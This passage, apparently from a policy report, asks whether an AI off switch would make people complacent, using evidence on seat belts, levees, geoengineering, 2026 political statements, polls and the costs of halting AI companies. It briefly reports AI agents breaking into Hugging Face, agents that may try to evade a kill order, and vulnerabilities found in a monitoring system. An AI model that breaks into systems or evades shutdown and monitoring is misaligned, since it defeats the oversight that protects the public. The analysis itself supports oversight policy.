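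National trends are weak evidence for such a claim because many things change at once. For instance, if more people take up motorcycling, more will die on motorcycles even if car drivers behave no differently. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found that seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants.

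US states passed seat belt laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, which allowed a better test. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used data on deaths and belt use from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as belt use rises, because a driver's belt cannot protect them. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant increase in these deaths, and found that each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year.

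Cohen and Einav could also explain why some earlier studies had seemed to support Peltzman. People are more likely to wear seat belts when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. When Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use caused by new laws, the apparent harm to others disappeared. However, they estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected. Riskier driving, as Peltzman predicted, might account for part of the gap, but the government may simply have been too optimistic about belts.

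Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added another 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. In their main analyses, they again found no effect on people outside the car. But when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside the car rose in three of four versions after states tightened an existing law. So drivers may become a little less careful, but there is no good evidence that this cancels the benefit.

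Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, doubt that most road safety research could settle whether protection makes drivers less careful. Volunteers in a controlled test risk neither injury nor money, so researchers cannot see how they would trade safety against speed on a real road. Police crash reports leave out every trip on which careful driving prevented a crash. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in aggregate data, such as comparisons between states, though researchers can use it to answer only a limited range of questions.

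Peltzman's idea has stronger support in car racing. Econlib cites a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. After head-and-neck restraints became compulsory, serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race went up. Racing drivers have more to gain from driving faster than commuters do, because it might win them the race rather than just save a few minutes.

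That difference fits Hedlund's 2000 review of the field. As *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises it, risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others, depending on how visible the protection is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. Racing drivers rate highly on all four, which would make risk compensation more likely.

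### Building behind levees

When a levee (an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land) makes people feel safe, they may build houses behind it. Geographers call this the levee effect. The houses may stand for a century, whereas a driver who feels too safe can slow down again within seconds. The evidence for the levee effect is also stronger than the evidence that protection makes drivers careless.

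Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared house building in American areas that gained a levee with house building in areas that had none. New levees increased the rate of residential development by more than 50%, an effect that weakened over time but was still present decades later. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* combined records of thousands of US levees with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, urban growth behind it generally sped up more than growth in the surrounding county, although in some counties growth slowed. The effect was stronger in the central and western United States. Regulation seems to have reversed it over the decades, so a government that protects a flood plain can also discourage people from building there.

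Building behind a levee can be reasonable. Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from 10% a year to 1%, and the number of houses behind it then grows from 100 to 150. The expected number of flooded houses falls from 10 a year to 1.5, but when a flood does come over the top, it reaches 150 houses instead of 100. Protection of this kind lowers the average loss but raises the worst one. That tradeoff is good for a town that can rebuild, but much worse if the worst loss is permanent, as some people fear an AI disaster would be.

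People behind a levee may also prepare less for the floods that remain. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) covers the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where a levee has run along only one bank since the 1960s. In two districts facing each other across the river, the population grew by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side and by 10 on the unprotected side. Ferdous and colleagues also compared death rates in two rural areas and two towns during the great flood of 2017. The last column of the table below multiplies those rates by the census populations.

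| Area | Protection | Population | Flood deaths per 100,000 | Implied deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Jamalpur | None | 146,000 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Rural Gaibandha | Levee | 111,000 | 3 | About 3 |
| Gaibandha town | Weaker levees | 68,000 | 1 | About 1 |
| Sirajganj town | Stronger levees | 160,000 | 2 | About 3 |

In both pairs, the better-protected area had the higher death rate, although in the rural pair the flood covered a similar share of the land. Ferdous and colleagues attribute this partly to complacency. However, the rates correspond to only about nine deaths across all four areas, so two or three chance events could have produced the pattern. The areas also differed in literacy and other conditions, and Ferdous and colleagues advise caution. They have much better evidence that people move in behind levees than that levees make residents careless.

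Official boundaries can have a similar effect even without a wall. In the United States, flood maps mark high-risk zones where owners face insurance and construction requirements. Building just outside a zone is cheaper, though the land may be nearly as likely to flood. A study of more than 2,300 counties, reported by the USGS, the federal geological survey, found that 24% of development was within 250 metres of a high-risk zone. The maps may not explain all of this, because Americans built many of their towns beside water long before the maps existed. A published trigger for an AI halt would also set a boundary, and companies could keep their models just on the permitted side, where the danger might be almost as great.

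### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, like an AI off switch, is a fallback that nobody has yet tried at full scale against a global danger. The most discussed method is to spray sulphur compounds high into the atmosphere, which imitates a large volcanic eruption. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) note in *Climate Games* that the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 lowered global temperatures by about half a degree Celsius, and that temperatures returned to normal by 1819. The effect is temporary, so the world would still have to cut its emissions. Many experts fear that even talking about such a cheap solution will weaken that effort.

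Some people expect protection to make them less careful. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* gave a representative sample of the British public one of two arguments, either that geoengineering would weaken other efforts against climate change or that it would not. Participants found the first argument more convincing. Climate sceptics, and people who cared more about their own success and status, were more likely to agree that the prospect of geoengineering would make them do less themselves. But people are often wrong about how they would behave, and sceptics may have had little intention of cutting emissions anyway.

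Studies that observe behaviour have mostly found no such effect. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* reports an online experiment with real money, in which 2,284 people from a representative US sample read about either solar geoengineering or something else. The researchers then recorded how much participants gave to climate charities and whether they clicked on links to climate petitions, and asked about their support for a carbon tax and their plans to reduce their own emissions. The groups did not differ significantly, and further tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter much.

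Merk and Wagner ran a much larger test on Facebook, with about 340,000 people. They compared messages about geoengineering with ordinary climate messages and looked at whether people then supported a large US environmental nonprofit. The geoengineering messages mostly neither raised nor lowered support. With so many participants, even a fairly small change should have been visible. But few people act on a charity's message on Facebook, so most participants were doing little that they could cut back.

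Merk and Wagner found exceptions when the messages came from extreme messengers or used extreme framings. These exceptions matter for AI because people who read a neutral description of a fallback also learn that scientists consider the danger serious enough to need one. A politician who assures voters that someone can always stop AI leaves out that danger. The experiments with balanced information therefore provide little evidence about how people would respond to that kind of reassurance.

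### Games with a disaster in them

In surveys, each person decides alone, but cutting emissions only works if many people do it. Researchers study that problem with what Andrews and colleagues call the disaster game. Each player in a group receives some money and can contribute part of it to a common defence. If the contributions reach a certain total, the group is safe and the players keep what they have left. Otherwise they have a good chance of losing it.

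In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry reports a version in which groups with differing interests could both cut emissions and deploy geoengineering. On average, players contributed more to cutting emissions when geoengineering was available, the opposite of what we would expect if the fallback made them complacent. In *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) followed this up by varying how well geoengineering worked and how certain players could be of its effects. Cooperation again generally increased.

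One plausible reason is that a player who dislikes geoengineering can make it unnecessary by contributing more. If so, the option worked as a threat, much as fear of a halt might make an AI company more careful. The games would then support the hope that a fallback deters carelessness, but only for fallbacks that people would rather avoid.

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline separated the people who control a fallback from the people who might rely on it. One player in each group, the "policymaker", decided about geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to contribute. Geoengineering alone could not prevent the disaster. The citizens did not contribute less when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers expected them to. That expectation damaged the group's defence, since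 a policymaker who fears complacency has a reason to hold back a useful technology.

This is the most interesting result for an AI off switch, because it suggests that officials' fear of complacency could itself do harm. Officials who wrongly believe that a switch would make everyone careless might refuse to build one, or keep it secret, and the public would lose the protection for no reason. These citizens did not relax, so anyone who cites complacency as an argument against an off switch should have some evidence that people would.

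An important weakness of the games is that players know exactly how well the fallback works. Andrews and colleagues describe full transparency as one of the games' strengths, because players know the rules and researchers know every incentive. But players who know that geoengineering is not enough have no reason to rely on it too much, whereas the harm in the simple model of complacency came from people who overrated the switch. The games can therefore show that well-informed people stay careful, but not that badly informed people would.

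### Complacency without complacent people

A fallback can also weaken other efforts through prices, even if nobody feels any safer. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models this for climate policy. A put is a financial contract that limits how much its owner can lose if a price falls, and the prospect of geoengineering similarly limits the expected damage from carbon. Lower expected damage justifies a lower carbon tax, which benefits fossil fuels and makes it less profitable to invent clean energy or ways to remove carbon from the air.

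Under the model's baseline calibration, deploying geoengineering holds down research on carbon removal until atmospheric carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, far above the 2026 level. The effect on research depends on whether people trust the fallback to last. Geoengineering crowds out removal research if it is certain to continue once begun, but increases that research when the model includes the risk of a sudden stop. The cost that society should assign to each tonne of carbon can be higher with geoengineering than without it.

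These results come from a calibrated model, not observations, but they describe an effect that a survey of individuals would not detect. The equivalent for AI would be a legislature that passed lighter safety rules because an off switch existed. Companies would then earn less from safety research and do less of it, even if every engineer worried as much as before. If investors and officials doubted that anyone would use the switch, alternatives to it would keep their value.

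### From drivers and voters to AI companies

The three fields differ from AI in ways that affect how much one can borrow from them.

| Protection | Who might relax | Who bears the loss | How often events test it | Can the risky activity go on while it is in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Drivers | Drivers and others on the road | Every day | Yes |
| Levees | Householders, builders, towns | Mostly the people behind the levee | Every few years or decades | Yes |
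| Solar geoengineering | Voters, governments, energy companies | Everyone | Never at full scale | Yes |
| AI off switch | AI companies, their customers, legislators | Potentially everyone | Never at full scale | No |

The last column gives some reason for optimism. A driver can still drive while wearing a seat belt, and an oil company could keep selling oil if the planet were cooled artificially. But a halt would stop an AI company's work, so the company has less reason to welcome the switch as a safety net. Its customers and the politicians who regulate it have less to lose from a halt, so the switch can more easily reassure them.

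Most of the reassuring results come from studies of individuals. Organisations can calculate what a fallback is worth to them and lobby for rules that suit them. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* argues that "moral hazard" is the wrong name for the worry that geoengineering will crowd out emission cuts, but that the effect is "clearly real" and that vested interests will surely use the technology as another excuse to do too little. Null results among Facebook users don't refute this prediction, because it is about companies and lobbies.

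Some evidence about organised groups supports the same conclusion. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* cites research suggesting that humanitarian intervention leads rebel groups to expect foreign help in future, and so encourages riskier strategies that cause more deaths overall. Although rebel leaders are a poor model for technology executives, they are closer to an AI company than motorists are in one respect, because they act strategically and gain from taking risks while other people bear much of the harm.

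Hedlund's four conditions help identify who is most likely to relax. Ordinary citizens have little control over how companies develop AI, so they have few precautions of their own to give up. A company has control and, with rivals close behind, a strong motive to go faster, but it would probably see a halt as a cost rather than as protection. Legislators could meet all four conditions. Having voted for the switch, they would know about it and might believe in it, and it would give them an excuse to avoid unpopular rules that only they can pass. None of the experiments described above tested real legislators. In Andrews and colleagues' game, the researchers assigned players the role of policymaker.

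Small, frequent risks are also a poor guide to a single large one. Road deaths are common enough for researchers to measure an effect of a few per cent. A levee stops the ordinary floods that would have reminded people that their area floods, which may be why the effect is easier to find there. If nobody had used an AI off switch, researchers would have no series of disasters from which to estimate its effect on how careful people are.

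The stakes in the experiments were also small. Clicking on a petition takes a few seconds, and the players in a disaster game risk only money that the researchers gave them. Maheshri and Winston criticize driving research on the same grounds, arguing that people who cannot lose much do not show how they would weigh a large loss against a large gain. An AI company might gain billions of dollars and the lead over its rivals by taking less care.

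A direct test would still be possible on a modest budget. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding a coordinated slowdown to their race game. Researchers could instead add a third player who can stop the race. They could tell some pairs that this player must stop it when the danger reaches a set level, others that the player may stop it, and the rest only that an off switch exists. If the pairs told only that a switch exists played Unsafe most often, that would be the first experimental evidence that vague confidence in an off switch makes AI development more dangerous.

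## Public statements and polls: is the idea of an AI off switch reassuring people?

In 2026 politicians, campaigners and companies talked about an AI "kill switch", several of them to reassure people. Their statements show how people promote an off switch, but not whether having one changes how anyone behaves. Polls are slightly better evidence on that question, because they record what the public wants after hearing such talk.

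### Trump's "little gear"

In an interview that Fox Business broadcast in April 2026, President Trump was asked whether AI needs safeguards or a "kill switch" and answered that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He may have meant either one, but he was evidently talking about something that ought to exist, not something already in place.

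By September Trump sounded more confident. When someone raised the danger of AI going rogue, he replied that "it's going to be fine" and added, "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear." He said the gear would stop a robot if people disliked it. Raw Story, a partisan news site hostile to Trump, reported the exchange in *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026). It also reported that David Pakman, a liberal commentator, said the answer would be funny if the subject were robot vacuum cleaners.

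The remark offers a future means of stopping AI as a reason not to worry now, which is what critics of the off switch fear. But Trump gave several other reasons that month, most of which had nothing to do with a switch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for AI development to slow down. Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said that AI would bring "more good than bad", according to Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026). In a social media post quoted in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

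At other times Trump denied the danger. *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'* (Nair, 2026) describes a live call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in which Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". A week later Trump said robots would not attack humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax does not need an off switch. Trump's most consistent argument was about China, and he was making it before he mentioned the "little gear". In early September he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It therefore seems unlikely that faith in an off switch made him want to go faster. More probably, he already wanted to go faster and found the switch a convenient answer to an awkward question. That is a weaker effect than moral hazard,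 but it could still do harm if the answer satisfies legislators who would otherwise have asked for safety rules.

Trump's June interview with Axios (2026) also raises the credibility problem. He said of AI's harms, "We are going to find the bad and we're going to stop it," but he did not want to shut down Anthropic, because the United States was beating China "by a lot". His confidence had some basis, since the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline that month. But shutting down a leading company is a much stronger measure, and Trump gave a reason not to use it even as he promised protection.

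### Brakes and acceleration

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act have made a more careful argument that also links the switch to speed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall called the bill "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate". He said developers who can monitor and shut down their AI agents "will ship faster, deploy into higher-stakes markets", and win customers from competitors who can't.

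Beall thus presents faster development, the effect that critics fear, as a benefit of the switch. Beall could reply that faster development is not a problem if the switch works, since a car with good brakes can be both faster and safer than a car with bad ones.

The comparison with cars makes an AI off switch seem more reassuring than it should, though. Drivers test their brakes on every trip, whereas an AI company might not discover a fault in its shutdown system until an emergency. The driver also decides when to brake and is in the car if it crashes. With AI, the decision might fall to a government, and most of the people at risk would have no say in how fast the company developed the technology.

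If an off switch opens "higher-stakes markets" to AI, as promised, it can also make a shutdown more disruptive. A hospital that buys an AI system only because the supplier can guarantee to shut it down has become more dependent on AI because of the switch. This matters less when one product fails and the hospital can change suppliers than when the government wants to stop all frontier AI.

Beall gave no evidence that developers with a shutdown capability release products faster. The statement was also meant to win votes for a bill, and Moran had made clear that a bill would have to let AI progress continue to win them: "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." A campaigner who privately wanted slower development might say the same thing to that audience.

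Companies have begun to sell shutdown tools to customers. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can stop a single AI agent or a whole company account and block the credentials an agent needs. The company says "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." OpenAI gave a similar assurance after the Hugging Face break-in, saying its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

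Such claims warrant some skepticism. OpenAI already knew how the break-in had happened when it made its claim, and the next incident may look different. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Customers who read only the sales material would have no reason to expect such vulnerabilities and could easily overrate the switch.

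### Advocates who want a halt

The announcement of the AI Kill Switch Act also includes support from people who want much less AI development than Beall does. Connor Leahy runs the US branch of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Leahy called the bill "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, an undated post that seems to be from 2023, proposes limiting the computing power available for AI development and setting up procedures to shut down advanced systems quickly. Companies would have their own shutdown procedures, governments would be able to stop several companies at once, and world leaders could warn each other about systems trained with a dangerous amount of computing power. ControlAI also wants regular drills, such as a full five-minute shutdown of all advanced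 AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that fail to comply. The drills are modeled on the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators test every hour.

Drills would improve the off switch by exposing faulty equipment. They would also give hospitals and banks practice at working without AI, which could make a real halt less disruptive. But a government that accepts five minutes without AI in a drill may still refuse to go without it for years.

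The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also sees the switch as less than a solution. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to Trump's April interview by saying that Trump was "exactly right". Aguirre argued that software safeguards would not be enough to control highly superhuman AI and that people would need to manage such systems through the chips that run them, but added that the institute believes nobody should build such AI at all.

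Even so, part of Aguirre's statement is very reassuring. Aguirre called hardware control "entirely feasible", compared it to shutting down an iPhone remotely, and said that the Future of Life Institute had built prototypes. About a year earlier, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis had judged that there were not even working prototypes of chips that could enforce limits on their own use. The institute may have made progress since, or the two groups may define "prototype" differently. Either way, a small demonstration does not show that the method would work on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it. A listener who remembers only the iPhone comparison would believe that control is nearly solved.

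Backing the switch did not make the institute less demanding. In September 2026 it called for immediate limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and in November it publicly condemned Anthropic for racing towards them. This is only weak evidence against the fear that supporters of an off switch will demand nothing more, because an organisation founded to reduce such risks is among the least likely to relax.

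MIRI predicted that people who disagree about a halt could still agree on building the means for one, and the list of the bill's supporters fits that prediction. But the supporters disagree about what the bill is for. Beall expects it to speed up AI, while Leahy hopes it will lead to tighter limits. A legislator can vote for it for either reason and then believe nothing more needs to be done.

### The 2023 dispute over conditional pauses

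In October 2023, people who wanted to slow AI down had a similar argument about whether pledges to pause AI development helped. Anthropic had just published a "responsible scaling policy", in which it promised to pause if its models developed dangerous abilities before it had adequate protections.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a demand to pause at once gives a government nothing specific to agree to, since it doesn't state what would allow work to resume. A "pause if" policy states both what would stop development and what must be true before it restarts. Companies could adopt such policies first, and governments could later turn them into law.

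Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, took a similar position in *We're Not Ready*. He would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause but did not expect one. He considered conditional policies a reasonable compromise because people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it did. He acknowledged that the policies carried risks but thought people could manage them.

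Simeon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied that the policies were "risk management done wrong". Other industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they are below that level. Campos argued that Anthropic had set no such level and that its triggers were too vague to bind it. Campos also objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it suggests that someone has established that scaling is responsible. Campos thought the policies understated the danger and would let companies carry on while appearing to have it under control. Other critics feared that governments would accept the promises in place of regulation.

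Three years later, the critics look right about resolve. Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause. Hubinger hoped governments would turn such promises into law, but the US federal government has not. When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu noted that developers had no obligation even to keep a working ability to intervene, let alone to stop when a trigger is met. The defenders could answer that a campaign for an immediate pause might have achieved no more, though there is no way to test that.

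The evidence that the pledge gave false comfort is much weaker. It did not comfort its defenders. Karnofsky already thought in 2023 that the world was unprepared. In September 2026 Hubinger, still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan for solving the problem. If the pledge falsely reassured anyone, it was people further from the work, such as legislators. But Congress has many other reasons for not passing AI laws, so its inaction is little evidence that the pledge reassured them.

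The critics predicted that companies would abandon their promises when keeping them became a disadvantage, and Anthropic's withdrawal supports this. They also predicted that the promises would lead other people to take fewer precautions, but nobody has shown that this happened.

### What the public wants

Polls from 2026 give no sign that the public feels safe. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) cite a Politico poll on both the danger of AI and a pause. Two other polls cover related questions.

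| Poll | Date | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Published 16 September 2026 | US adults | The risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity" | Six in ten see at least a moderate risk |
| Politico | Published 16 September 2026 | US adults | Pausing AI development | Half say it should be paused |
| AI Policy Institute | Made public by 23 July 2026 | US voters | Requiring developers to guarantee that they can shut AI down | 86% in favour |
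| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Made public by mid-September 2026 | Americans | A new data centre in their own community | 61% opposed, including 54% of Republicans |

The 86% figure comes from the announcement of the AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu's office gave neither the exact question nor the number of voters polled. The wording could make a large difference. Almost anyone would agree that a company should be able to turn off a dangerous machine, but fewer might if the question mentioned higher prices or a lead for China. The Annenberg figure is only indirect evidence of people's views on AI risk, since they may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills. But it does show that Trump's enthusiasm for data centres has not persuaded most Republicans to accept one nearby.

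If the polls on a switch and on a pause had asked the same people, at least 36% would have favoured the switch without saying that they wanted a pause. The real figure could differ, because the polls were taken at different times and one covered voters while the other covered all adults. But the gap in support is large enough to suggest that many Americans like the idea of being able to stop AI and do not want to stop it yet.

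This result fits MIRI's hope of attracting people who are not ready for a halt, but someone worried about complacency would expect it too. Perhaps some of the 36% would want a pause if they did not think a switch could protect them. Pollsters could separate the two explanations by describing an off switch to a random half of respondents before asking everyone about a pause. With 1,000 people in each half, they would probably detect a drop in support of six or seven percentage points.

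The figures are also relevant to officials' resolve. If half of adults already want a pause, a president who ordered a halt would have some public support. But people give nothing up by favouring a pause in a poll, and their support might fall if a halt took away tools they use at work or lasted years instead of the months they had imagined.

No pollster appears to have asked the same question about pausing AI both before and after kill switches became a political topic. Even with such polls, any comfort that people took from talk of a switch would be hard to separate from their alarm at other events. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, and by September the head of a leading AI company was asking for a slowdown. Politico published its poll too soon after Trump's "little gear" remark to show how the public responded to it. The results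 do show that alarm outweighed any comfort in September, five months after Trump first told Fox Business that there should be a switch.

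## Economic and strategic data: how the cost of a halt has grown

A president who ordered a halt to AI development in late 2026 would impose much larger losses than one who had ordered it in 2023. Under the cost-loss rule, officials would therefore need a higher probability of disaster to justify a halt, even though Politico found that half of American adults may want a pause. Nobody appears to have estimated what a halt to frontier AI would cost, but the companies' accounts and contracts provide indirect evidence.

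### Revenue

Annualised revenue is a company's recent sales, usually over about a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from a post by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, which Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* summarises. OpenAI's figure for October 2026 comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figures come from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and its latest comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

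| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.09 billion (January 2024) | About $2 billion |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | $9 billion | Over $29 billion |
| October 2026 | About $50 billion | About $81 billion | About $131 billion |

The combined figure grew almost nineteenfold in 22 months. Annualised figures can overstate a company's sales, and OpenAI's October figure was $20 billion lower than the figure it had given investors a month earlier. OpenAI's actual sales from July to September were $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Anthropic's were $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $108 billion, still about 15 times the 2024 rate.

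Revenue is only a rough guide to what a halt would cost. Many customers would presumably pay more than they do now rather than go without AI, so their loss could exceed AI companies' lost sales. But some could limit their loss by returning to older software or hiring people, and a ban on training new models would leave the existing ones in service.

Spending on data centres has grown at a similar pace, judging by the computing capacity OpenAI uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Friar told critics of the company's spending that revenue had grown in proportion. If that relationship holds, a government that limits AI companies' chips also limits their sales.

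### Contracts and debt

By autumn 2026, Anthropic had committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with some payments due as late as 2045. Some of the contracts oblige it to pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less, so it would save little by stopping. The contracts therefore make a commitment to halt less credible, unlike the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, which would cost him money if he gave in.

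Anthropic could probably afford a short halt. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand in October. It raised nearly $118 billion more by selling shares in November, giving it over three times the $70.7 billion that falls due in the year after September. But Anthropic expects to owe $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and its cash would cover only about 55% of that, even if it spent nothing on wages. A halt lasting decades, as MIRI proposes, would ruin the company unless its contracts excused it from paying when a government forbids the work.

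OpenAI is less able to afford a halt. Its operating loss from July to September was more than $10.9 billion, which exceeded its revenue for the same period. A halt would cut some of its costs but make investors less willing to cover the rest.

The companies on the other side of these contracts would lose revenue too. Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for cloud services, and it is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through 2029, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. SpaceX also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so a halt that covered both companies would reduce its computing revenue and hurt its own AI business.

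Much of the construction relies on borrowed money. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimates these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

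That total gives a sense of scale, but it is not a forecast of the loss from a halt, since data centres could still run existing models or do other work. If a halt cost the full $4 trillion and prevented a disaster that would do $40 trillion of damage, officials would need to put the probability of that disaster above 10% for the expected benefit to exceed the cost.

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England credits AI investment with supporting global growth but calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread. A halt, which the Bank was not considering, would be a sudden shock that could spread in this way. Investors had already revised their expectations of AI companies' earnings several times that year with limited effects on other markets, but a halt would be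 a far more severe test.

### Shareholders and customers

Until 2026, relatively few people owned shares in the companies that specialise in frontier AI. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, as Nolan notes in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Anthropic followed in November, when investors bought $93.5 billion of its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

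Public listings spread ownership of AI companies to people who never chose to invest in AI. Many Americans save for retirement through index funds, which automatically buy the shares in a stock market index. Choe's *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't* (2026) explains that Nasdaq changed its rules to let some very large companies into the Nasdaq 100 index after only 15 trading days. SpaceX joined in July, and Anthropic could join under the same rule before the end of the year. If one AI company failed, each saver might lose only a small part of a pension. But a halt would hit many of an index's largest companies on the same day, and politicians would hear about it from those savers.

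Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. They included Nvidia, AMD and an arm of TSMC, which design or make the chips that Anthropic's models need. Some of the chip suppliers that MIRI's plan relies on now own part of a frontier developer. The shares probably don't change their incentives much, since all seven together bought less than 2% of Anthropic and the chipmakers would lose far more from falling chip sales.

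In a halt, customers would lose a service but not their savings. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in at least $10 million. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a government that wanted to cut off access to the models would need help from companies that sell that access.

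Spending on AI does not measure how hard it would be for a customer to manage without it. A bank that spends millions on one company's model might still be able to switch to another's within weeks, unless a halt covered them all. Ordinary users depend on the models in ways that barely show up in company accounts. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar mentions people who use ChatGPT to understand their symptoms and prepare for doctor's visits.

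Dependence on AI may deepen as it takes on longer tasks. Anthropic hopes that customers will use millions of AI agents on assignments lasting weeks, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). An abrupt shutdown could leave much work half finished, with few employees who know how to complete it.

How much each group loses depends heavily on what a government stops.

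| Group | If only new training stops | If frontier models also stop running |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They keep today's models but get no better ones | They lose the service and cannot switch to a comparable one |
| AI companies | They keep much of their revenue but may owe money for idle capacity | They lose most of their revenue and still owe the money |
| Shareholders | They lose the growth they had paid for | They could lose most of their investment |
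| Lenders and suppliers | They get less new business | They may not get paid |

A halt on training alone would be much easier for hospitals and banks to bear than one that also shut down existing models. Its costs would fall mainly on people who had invested in the expectation of growth. But it would not help if the danger came from a model already in use.

### The lead over China

A halt would also have a strategic drawback, which President Trump gave as his reason for refusing one. On 26 September 2026, shortly after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said people who wanted a slowdown were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026).

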